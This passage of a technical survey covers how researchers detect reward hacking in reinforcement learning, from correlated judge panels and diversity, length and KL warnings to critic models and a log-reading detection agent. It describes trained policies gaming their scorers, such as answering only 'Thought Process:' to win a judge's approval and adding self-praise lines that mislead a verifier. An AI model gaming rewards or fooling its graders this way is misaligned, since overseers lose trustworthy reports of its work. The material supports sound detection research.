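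In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from scratch for each task and model size, then fine-tuned each one five times, changing only the random seeds. The resulting 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. The team then trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and had the scorers rank new summaries every 2,000 steps. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the scorers came from different pretraining runs. A team can track this decline without any correct answers, but it doesn't show that the policy's outputs are bad.

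Scorers with different pretraining also made better ensembles. When such an ensemble picked the best of many summaries, a larger scorer rated its pick above the starting model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose scorers shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single scorer.

Some tricks still got high scores from every scorer, so penalising disagreement would not have helped. About 8% of the answers in a chatbot's preference data contained lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more scorers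 with a shared bias only brings training closer to the policy that the bias favours.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error a panel can hide. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the panel's average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

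expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Disagreement and the variance of the average score's error always add up to σ², the variance of a single judge's error, so any error that doesn't show up as disagreement remains in the average. With four judges and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.75 and an average-error variance of 0.25. If the correlation between errors is 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.075 and the average-error variance rises to 0.925. The judges then nearly always agree, and averaging their scores removes almost none of the error.

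If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, the scores will be exactly the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error of this kind can't be identified from the judges' scores alone without further assumptions. A team needs outside evidence, such as exact answers or human verdicts, to detect it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of J judges with an average error correlation of ρ is worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent votes, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

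Kohli estimated that the majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time if the nine models' errors had been independent. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. People often disagree about such sentences too, so the numbers may not apply to grading a policy. They are still a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as proof.

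The composition of a panel matters more than its size. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A judge from a new family therefore adds more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel. This panel was more accurate than any of its members, unlike Kohli's.

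Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth only about 1.5 votes. In another test, they used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores instead of using one judge's clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. More elaborate weightings did not clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

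Judges can also disagree when no agent is gaming the reward. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), three vision-language models rated simulated robot attempts. They mostly agreed on simple tasks but differed more on stacking, contact and soft objects, which require finer spatial judgement. The researchers kept the two judges that agreed most. This makes ratings more consistent, but a team looking for gaming could lose its most independent judge by doing the same. Such a team can avoid mistaking task difficulty for gaming by comparing disagreement on the same tasks before and during training.

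### A fault that image scorers overlooked

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show the uses and limits of looking for disagreement between scorers. They trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, with several rewards, including HPS, which predicts which images people prefer, and GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. While training on one scorer, they tracked the model's scores on the others.

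Disagreement between scorers revealed when a model had learned tricks that suited a particular scorer. When HPS was the reward, HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but scores for showing the right objects fell and the images became oversaturated. When GDino was the reward, the objects matched the prompt better but aesthetic scores fell. Combining the two rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains.

The researchers then looked at the images and found faults under every reward, including the combined one. People had duplicated limbs, tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether existing scorers could recognise such faults, the team used 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one faulty one. A scorer got 1 point for rating the sound image higher and 0.5 for a tie, so guessing would average 50%.

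| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| GDino | 58% |
| ORM | 56% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| MANIQA | 39% |

Some of these scorers predict human taste, some check the content and others measure image quality, but none reliably penalised structural faults. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, and Aesthetic Score and MANIQA more often scored the faulty image higher. A panel of these scorers could easily have passed the faulty images.

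On a separate benchmark, GPT-4o, a general-purpose judge, rated the realism of images that Janus-Pro generated before and after training with HPS. Realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1-billion-parameter version but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Once people had seen the fault, the team needed only about 200 labelled images to build a scorer for it, ArtifactReward. They used the images to refine a prompt for a small vision-language model to detect unrealistic artifacts. ArtifactReward correctly identified the image without artifacts 80% of the time. Adding it to the training reward improved the realism ratings that GPT-4o gave the images, for both model sizes and with all five rewards the team tried.

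## Warnings in the policy's own outputs: lost diversity, shrinking answers and drift

A panel of judges costs money at every checkpoint, and all its members can miss the same fault. A team can calculate some warning signs from the policy's outputs and probabilities, without another judge. These signs work because once the policy finds something that earns a high score on almost any prompt, training usually makes it more common at the expense of other behaviour.

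### What to calculate

The most direct measurement is variety. A team generates n outputs for one prompt, measures how far apart each pair is, and takes the average:

diversity = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

For images, the distance d usually comes from a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, so two similar scenes are close together even if their pixels differ. The Vendi score uses the same comparisons to estimate how many distinct outputs there are. To calculate it, researchers divide the table of similarities between the n outputs by n, find the eigenvalues λ of the result and compute exp(−Σ λ log λ). A hundred identical images score 1, a hundred completely different ones score 100, and a hundred split evenly among five completely different images score 5. If the policy comes to rely on an exploit, its outputs become more alike and both measures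 fall.

Entropy shows how undecided the policy is at each step. If a language model gives each possible next token a the probability p(a), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

and the team averages it over the tokens of many answers. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. A policy that has settled on a stock phrase hardly hesitates over the next word, so its entropy is low.

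Answer length is the average number of tokens per response. It falls when a short trick earns as much reward as a full answer and rises when the scorer rewards extra material.

KL divergence measures drift from the starting policy. If π(y) is the trained policy's probability of an answer y and π₀(y) is the starting policy's, then

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers written by the trained policy

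An exploit that the starting policy rarely used forces this number up. If the exploit's share of outputs grows from p₀ to p, the KL divergence must be at least

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

For a rise from 0.1% to 94%, the KL divergence is about 6.3. Computing it takes only a copy of the starting policy, whereas the self-internalization gap, which also compares log-probabilities, needs a rubric.

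### A policy that wrote only the opening line

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapsed training run in which response length and KL divergence both changed sharply. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question with the policy's response and the correct answer, and replied "YES" or "NO". A "YES" earned a reward of 1.

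Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while KL divergence surged, unlike in a run that did not collapse. The cause became clear only from the responses themselves. The scorer was accepting openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." with no solution after them.

After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with a single sentence in which it promised to solve the problem step by step. At these rates, two random questions would get identical responses 89% of the time. The scorer still marked about 90% of the responses correct.

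The run had a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.01. A divergence of 6.3 therefore lowers the reward by about 0.06 points, compared with the 1 point for a "YES" (before the training program rescaled the rewards). A penalty this weak does little to prevent an exploit, but the divergence is still worth plotting.

Zhao and colleagues then tested how widespread the weakness was by submitting ten empty responses, including a single colon, to a range of judges. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. GPT-4o accepted the promise to solve the problem step by step on 15% to 54%. Asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the errors on some test sets and increased them on others. They had more success training two new judges on 20,000 extra examples in which a response stopped after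 its first sentence and counted as wrong. The smaller judge accepted the empty responses at most 2.9% of the time.

### Does length fall before accuracy?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the clearest claim that answers shrink before the damage occurs, early enough to serve as a warning. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on one problem at a time. A program, rather than a learned scorer, gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct. The fault lay in the training example, a geometry problem that the model could get right by writing "40" with no reasoning, so training rewarded the guess.

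| | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 510.7 tokens | 45.7 tokens |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy on AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy on OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Most of the drop in length came within the first 20 steps. The researchers report that it came before accuracy fell on these three problem sets, and they recommend length as an early sign of collapse. The order makes sense, since the policy can shorten its answers before the missing reasoning greatly lowers its accuracy.

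But this is a single run on one deliberately chosen problem, and the researchers do not say how many steps separated the two declines. Training on one problem also makes a shortcut unusually easy to learn, because the same number is always right. The result shows that length can give early warning, but not how much warning to expect when a language model grades answers to thousands of different questions.

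The same study shows that shrinking answers can be a false alarm. When the researchers trained the model on problems that it already solved in all eight attempts, its answers became shorter because it had learned to calculate more directly, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.0% to 67.6%.

KL divergence was a further clue in the one-problem runs. The researchers plotted one easy, one medium and one hard problem. The policy reached a high reward on all three, but it had to move much further from its starting point on the hard one. They suggest that a high reward on a hard problem may come from a lucky guess or a shortcut. Still, training on a hard problem didn't always do damage. One of the ten they tried raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64.0% to 71.4%, the second-best result of all 30 one-problem runs, while another lowered it to 48.0%.

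### Image generators that repeat themselves

Image generators provide the best evidence on lost variety, because a team can easily compare a hundred pictures made from one prompt. Many current generators are flow models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed how to train them with reinforcement learning. The method adds fresh noise at each step so that the policy tries different images, then makes images more likely if they score above the average for the same prompt.

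In one experiment, the reward was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Without a KL penalty, the policy reached a PickScore of 23.41 and separate measures of image quality did not fall, but visual diversity collapsed. With the penalty, it kept its diversity and still reached 23.31, though training took longer. The team concluded that the penalty did more than early stopping would. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, by contrast, the two had the same effect.

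In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantified the collapse. They trained the image generator FLUX on 37,523 prompts with PickScore as the reward, then generated 100 images for each of 85 other prompts. They measured variety with DINO, an image-recognition network that was not part of the reward.

| | PickScore | Average distance between images | Vendi score |
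|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Flow-GRPO with a variety term | 0.246 | 0.61 | 3.61 |

Training reduced the variety in 100 images from the equivalent of about five completely different images to fewer than three. Losing this much variety was not necessary to reach that reward. When Tan and colleagues added a reward term that discouraged visually similar images, the images were more varied and PickScore ended slightly higher than with plain Flow-GRPO. They also found that a video generator's clips for each prompt became more alike as the reward rose.

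It is debatable whether this loss of diversity counts as gaming. Five other scorers, not used in training, also rated the images higher after plain Flow-GRPO. Those ratings are not conclusive, since Hong and colleagues found that image scorers overlook malformed bodies and objects, but someone who asks for one portrait may really get a better one. An illustrator who asks for twenty ideas, however, gets the same face twenty times, and a scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect the repetition. *Flow-GRPO* counts lost diversity as reward hacking in its own right. That makes sense if variety is part of the task, in which case the diversity measure is a held-out measure of success as well as a warning.

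Quality can eventually fall as well. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work on image generators in which rewards kept rising while diversity and visual quality declined.

### Why an accurate scorer also narrows the outputs

Suppose the images for a prompt fall into several types, such as front views and side views. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how the share wₖ of each type changes during training:

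dwₖ/dt = wₖ × (mean score of type k − mean score of all images)

This is the tilt rule applied repeatedly. With two types of image, the ratio of their shares grows as exp((r₁ − r₂)t), where r₁ and r₂ are their mean scores. If the types start equally common and their scores differ by only 0.02, the higher-scoring type makes up 88% of the images at t = 100 and 99.8% at t = 300. A KL penalty stops the process partway. With β = 0.1, the higher-scoring type would settle at 55%.

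Lost diversity shows that training has pushed hard toward whatever the scorer scores highly, which makes any scoring errors do more harm. It doesn't prove that the scorer is wrong, because the equation works the same way whether the extra 0.02 reflects what people like or a quirk of the scorer.

The *DiverseGRPO* remedy sorts the images for each prompt into groups that look alike and gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the total number of images for the prompt and n is the number in that image's group. If 20 of 24 images show an elephant from the front and 4 show it from the side, each front view gets a bonus of 1.10 and each side view gets 2.45, before weighting. In one run, a rare side view appeared at step 720, and the bonus helped the policy keep producing them. In three combinations of generator and scorer, the method produced images that were 14% to 19% more varied than those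 from plain Flow-GRPO, with about the same quality.

### When entropy and KL divergence miss the collapse

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, entropy was useless as a warning because it stayed constant while the images grew more alike. At each step, the generator predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the program adds random noise of a fixed size. The entropy of that step depends only on the size of the noise and the number of values in the image, and training changes neither. Entropy would therefore stay the same even if every prompt led to a single picture with small variations. Language models don't have this problem, because training changes the token probabilities from which their entropy is calculated.

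KL divergence does change in flow models, but it can underrate the changes that matter most. For each step it equals

KL = ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2 × variance of the added noise)

where μ and μ₀ are the centres predicted by the trained and starting policies. The *DiverseGRPO* team found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety among finished images, because these steps settle the overall composition. The noise is also largest there, so the formula divides early differences by the biggest number. A policy can lose much of its range of compositions while the KL divergence grows relatively little.

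A KL penalty usually preserves some variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) compared training with and without one in four combinations of image generator and scorer. The penalty raised the Vendi score in all four, for example from 36.90 to 43.73, and the final reward was also higher in three. A CLIP-based distance hardly changed in two combinations and fell slightly in another, so the result of a diversity check depends partly on which network measures the distances.

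It is hard to find a robot or game study that plots a learned scorer's reward against variety in this way. The closest example is the simulated arm whose final positions clustered along the camera's line of sight, but the students measured where the arm stopped after training, not how its range of behaviour shrank. Similar behaviour is also harder to interpret in robots than in images. A robot that has learned to open a drawer well should do it in much the same way each time, so similar rollouts are weak evidence of gaming. A robot that made the same movement when the target was somewhere else would be stronger evidence.

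### Outliers inside the scorer

Another warning comes from the scorer's internal representation of an answer, the list of numbers it calculates just before the score. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer to keep the information in this representation that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. An ordinary scorer may use length as a shortcut because people often preferred longer answers. The extra training objective, called an information bottleneck, penalizes the scorer for every detail it keeps.

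In this scorer's representation, the answers of an over-optimised policy included many outliers, far from the answers of the starting policy. The team did not see this in scorers without a bottleneck. They turned the observation into a number, the Cluster Separation Index:

1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters by their representations, and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the distance d from each centre to the nearest answer by the starting policy.
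3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest starting answer, and 10 form another at a distance of 8. The index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. If the distant cluster grows to 40 of the 100 answers, the index rises to 350. Because the index is a sum, a team has to use the same number of answers at every checkpoint.

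Miao and colleagues found that the index rose when outliers appeared, and that the link between outliers and over-optimisation held across a broad range of datasets. They propose stopping training when the index jumps, which would not require a gold model. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score eventually fell when the policy trained on an ordinary scorer but kept rising with InfoRM.

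A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), gives each answer its own outlier score, the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations. If the representation were a single number instead of a list, this would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Gamed answers stood out, while normal answers from trained policies stayed close to those of the starting policy. Scoring each answer is more practical than scoring the whole batch, because a reviewer can start with the most unusual answers.

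Both methods need a scorer trained with an information bottleneck, which excludes a commercial language model used as a judge. They also measure how unusual an answer is, not how bad, so they could wrongly flag a policy that had learned to write much better answers. They may also miss an exploit that the starting policy already used occasionally, because the nearest starting answer in step 2 would be another example of the same exploit and the distance would be small.

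### Long, varied and familiar exploits

An alarm that detects only shrinking answers would miss verbosity, one of the most common exploits. Wang and colleagues list it among the surface features that preference-trained scorers tend to reward, along with agreeable tone and formatting. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied grew much longer as their overall quality fell. A team should therefore look for sharp changes in length in either direction.

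Comparing outputs for one prompt can also miss a trick that still allows varied outputs. The model that steered every story towards a wedding could write many different weddings, so a team should also measure the distances between outputs for different prompts. That check would also have caught the policy that answered "Thought Process:" to nearly every question.

KL divergence is least sensitive to bad behaviour that was common from the start. In the main drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14.1% to about 25% of rollouts. By the formula for the minimum KL divergence, that rise requires only about 0.04, and the accompanying rise in successes requires about 0.03. The policy's actual divergence may have been much larger, but it would not have distinguished the improvement from the damage.

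Genuine improvement also changes most of these signals. A policy that gets better at arithmetic should give the same answer more often, with less uncertainty and perhaps in fewer words, and it has to move away from its starting point to improve. Gao and colleagues could say at what KL divergence quality would peak only after fitting their curve to the gold model's scores. No fixed threshold therefore works for every task. A healthy run with the same policy and similar prompts is a better baseline, such as the run that Zhao and colleagues compared with their collapsed one. If a new run departs sharply from that baseline, a reviewer can read outputs from just before and just after the change. In the collapsed run, this would have revealed the exploit within a few lines.

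## A second model that examines the behaviour

A fall in variety or a jump in KL divergence shows that the policy has changed, but someone still has to read the outputs to find out how. A behaviour critic is a second model that does this reading. It answers an open question, such as "What is wrong with this behaviour, and why?", with a written finding, whereas a second scorer gives each rollout a number.

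*RoboGaze* (2026), a study of critics for robot videos, gives the example of a clip in which a robot's hand passes through a cup. The scorer VideoScore2 rated the clip 4 out of 5 for visual quality, for matching the instruction and for physical consistency. The critic reported that the hand went through the cup between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, described the evidence and graded the severity. A person can watch those 0.7 seconds to check the report. Asking a critic an open question can also reveal faults that nobody has named in advance, whereas the CriticHack check required someone to think of the wrong drawer first.

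### GPT-4V as a critic of robot videos

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early and thorough test of this idea in *Task Success is not Enough*. They studied robots that complete a task in an undesirable way, such as handing someone scissors points first. An ordinary success check passes such rollouts.

The team collected 175 short videos of 51 household tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases. Each case had an instruction, two videos with the same fault, a satisfactory video, a list of the faults and a written description of the faulty video. For safety, people recorded most of the videos with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper. OpenAI's GPT-4V received up to 30 frames from a video and could report any number of undesirable behaviours, including none.

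GPT-4V found 69% of the listed faults (recall), and 62% of its critiques described a real fault (precision). The researchers judged precision by hand, because GPT-4V could notice a real fault that the annotators had left off the list.

Most of the mistakes came from weak visual grounding, meaning that GPT-4V described events that did not happen in the video. The team counted 116 such errors in 262 critiques. When they gave GPT-4 the written description instead of the frames, it located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. The description made the task easier by picking out the relevant events, but the result suggests that the model could identify bad behaviour from text and often couldn't detect from the frames whether it had occurred.

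To find out how much GPT-4V would benefit from better grounding, people told it which events in its critiques had not happened, and it revised its answers.

| | GPT-4V alone | With perfect grounding feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults found (recall) | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| Critiques that were valid (precision) | 62.2% | 98.0% |
| Faulty videos criticised | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Satisfactory videos left uncriticised | 6.1% | 98.2% |

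On its own, GPT-4V criticised 93% of the faulty videos and 94% of the satisfactory ones, so its criticism didn't help distinguish them. If 100 of 1,000 rollouts were faulty, GPT-4V would flag 93 of them at these rates, along with about 845 sound ones. A reviewer would do just as well picking rollouts at random. With perfect feedback, GPT-4V would flag 78 faulty rollouts and about 16 sound ones. This is a best case, because the feedback came from people who had watched the videos.

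GPT-4V did better when it compared two videos. When one was satisfactory and the other faulty, it preferred the satisfactory one 95.6% of the time. But when both were faulty or both were satisfactory, it called one perfect and invented a flaw in the other.

Its explanations were also less reliable than its detections. Only 69% of the critiques that found a real fault also gave a cause the robot could act on. In a test with a real robot, GPT-4V correctly detected that sauce had dripped onto the counter while the robot moved a spoon from a jar to a bowl, but its critique left out that the robot should have let the spoon drip over the jar first. In response, the language model programming the robot changed the spoon's path, but the robot still moved the spoon away from the jar immediately.

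### What newer critics do better

Later studies used other videos, so their scores aren't directly comparable with these, but false alarms are still common when researchers simply ask a model to look for faults. *RoboGaze* tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 914 clips, of which 210 had no visible fault. When prompted to reason step by step, the models reported no faults in an average of only 17% of the faultless clips, and no model exceeded 23%.

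The team's own system uses the same models but divides the work. A model first writes down what the instruction requires and what the scene contains. It then goes through the video in four-second windows and groups them by subtask. For each subtask, the system chooses up to three of six specialist prompts, each covering one kind of fault. Finally, a verifier rechecks every reported fault and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another report of the same event.

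With this system, the average share of faultless clips left uncriticised rose to 85%, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 91%, close to the 93% agreement among human annotators. The verifier made the biggest difference. When the team removed it from the version based on Gemma4-31B, a smaller open model, that share fell from 86% to 21%, while the share of severe faults found rose from 91% to 94%. The verifier therefore prevented many false alarms but also rejected a few real faults. All the clips came from video generators, and some showed physically impossible events, so the system may do better or worse on recordings of real robots.

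Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, tested critics on rollouts from robot benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robots by writing numerical commands, each with a note on what the action was meant to achieve. The critic, also GPT-6 Astra, received the task, the note and images from before and after the action. It returned a verdict, a type of failure and a short explanation. On 400 actions that people had labelled, the verdict was right 79% of the time, a modest result given that a critic that always answered "failed" would have scored 66%. The critic was better at diagnosis, and named the right type for 81% of the failed actions.

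The annotators then rechecked every action on which they and the critic disagreed, and accepted the critic's answer in most cases. Counting those answers as correct raises both figures above 90%. But the lower figures are the safer estimate, because the annotators knew the critic's answers when they rechecked, and they did not recheck the actions on which they and the critic agreed, where both might have made the same mistake.

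Without the notes, the critic's verdicts were right only 25% of the time, mostly because it gave inconclusive verdicts. The same movement can be an unfinished reach or a failed grasp, depending on its purpose. Many robot policies can't write such notes. A policy could also game the method, because the critic judges each action against the policy's own note. If a policy wrote that it would open the upper drawer and then did so, the action could pass even though the task was to open the middle one.

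These critiques are now cheap enough to run on large numbers of rollouts. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 400 actions cost $26. The team also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on 12,844 annotated actions. It scored 76% on verdicts and 74% on types of failure, at a cost of 79 cents.

### Planting a bias to locate the onset

These robot studies show how well critics recognise bad behaviour, but nobody in them trained a policy to exploit a scorer. To test whether a critic can find gaming in a training run, researchers need to know when the gaming began. CHERRL, the training environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this possible. Its biased judge adds a bonus to an unbiased judge's "clean" score if the answer contains a chosen feature:

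training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers used four features: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each bonus on each of two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. It did not appear with the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there.

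The team tracked two quantities at every training step to locate the onset. The reward gap is the average training reward minus the average clean score. Since each bonus adds 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers earned the bonus. Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, as detected by a fixed text-matching rule. The onset is the first step at which both quantities, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds.

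Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried twelve, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common result as the reference onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

| Prompts and rewarded feature | Reference onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
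| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

A narrow range means the shortcut took over suddenly. The format bonus has a range of 142 steps, so a single onset step describes that run poorly.

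To check the labels, five of the researchers independently rated the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from four of the runs, without knowing which training step each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 of the answers, and at least three agreed on every answer.

### Why some shortcuts appear sooner

All the bonuses were the same size, yet the onsets differ by 410 steps. The researchers explain this with the odds ratio in the last column, which they calculated from the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun. They divided answers into good ones, with a clean score above 0.5, and poor ones. If P is the share of a group that contains the feature, the odds are P/(1 − P), and

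odds ratio = odds among good answers / odds among poor answers

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. A ratio of 0.53 would result if self-praise appeared in 10% of poor answers and 5.6% of good ones.

By the tilt rule, if a friendly closing line often accompanies good advice, the clean score helps make that line more common, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. If self-praise mostly accompanies poor answers, their low clean scores work against the bonus, so training doesn't clearly favour self-praise until the policy produces enough good answers that contain it.

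Within each set of prompts, features with higher odds ratios always had earlier onsets, even when the team changed the weight of the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1. The order isn't perfect across the two sets, since the feature with the highest ratio had the third-earliest onset. Even the early shortcuts had ratios close to 1, so they were about as common in poor answers as in good ones. The clearest result is that features associated with poor answers took much longer to spread. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six runs.

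After its onset, a shortcut spreads faster if the policy can produce it easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the particular words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. In the format run, prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other shortcuts spread much faster.

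The gaming reduced the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the policy improved from 42.8 to 47.4 when it trained without a planted bias, but reached only 44.4 with the word bonus and 43.2 with the tone bonus. With the self-praise bonus, it fell to 36.1.

### An agent that reads the training logs

The same researchers built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language-model critic that investigates the log of a completed run. The log contains the prompts, rubrics, answers, training steps and rewards. The agent doesn't have access to the clean scores, the bonuses or the reference onsets, and nobody tells it which feature to look for. It can read answers from any step, calculate statistics, write Python programs and record its hypotheses.

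A successful investigation usually goes like this:

1. Compare answers from early, middle and late in training.
2. Propose a shortcut that might explain the change.
3. Measure how common it is at several steps.
4. Search more closely around the steps where it increases.
5. Report an onset with supporting evidence, or finish without an alert if no explanation holds up.

In one VerInstruct run, the agent noticed that answers increasingly used "empower" and related words. It counted these words at different steps, found that they were becoming more common in high-scoring answers, and placed the onset at step 115, one step before the reference onset of 116.

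The better of the two versions, based on Qwen3.5-plus, detected gaming in all six runs. Its average estimates were 4 to 16 steps from the reference in five runs. In the format run, its average estimate was 82 steps late but still within the wide reference range. The total error was 120 steps. An investigation cost about 5 cents.

Comparing different points in training was essential. Two simpler monitors, also based on Qwen3.5-plus, read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both missed the gaming in three of the six runs, even though one could see the rewards. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found gaming in every run, but its total error ranged from 198 to 420 steps, depending on the underlying model. Its lowest error, 198 steps, came with Qwen3.5-plus, so the specialised procedure helped even when the underlying model was the same.

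An agent can also recognise gaming but misjudge when it began. During development, a version that used an older model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints of the "empower" run. It reported that gaming began at step 631, the end of training, because the shortcut was obvious there. The gaming had actually begun more than 500 steps earlier.

The agent described the shortcuts less accurately than it estimated when they began. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, its estimate was only seven steps late, but it described the problem as padding with commentary about the answer. A team that changed its reward based on that label could fix the wrong thing, so someone should read the quoted evidence first. All six test runs contained gaming, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a healthy run.

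### Two extra criteria for a rubric

Self-praise also appears when nobody plants a bias. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A second model, the verifier, checked each answer against a rubric, and Maverick earned a reward of 1 only if the answer met every criterion. Early in the project, Maverick began to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" These lines misled the verifier into passing answers that should have failed.

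The team added two questions to every rubric: whether the response was clean, without odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and whether it was complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because the reward was all or nothing, a response that failed either one earned no reward. The researchers also fine-tuned the verifier on human judgements, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

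He and colleagues report that the added criteria solved the problem in their experiments, and that the artifacts and overlong answers tended to return when they removed the criteria. They give examples but no rates, so we can't tell how many answers were affected. The finished policy improved from 51.4% to 58.1% on the team's benchmark, which was graded by a different model.

Once a critic, whether a person or a model, has described a trick, a team can often turn the description into a specific question for the scorer. However, the question covers only that trick. A critic can also be gamed when its verdict becomes part of the reward, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

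### When the critic and the scorer share a weakness

If the critic and the scorer share a bias, both can miss the same trick, as judges on a panel can. CHERRL did not test this directly, because the researchers wrote the bias into one judge's instructions and nothing in the setup gave the detection agent the same preference.

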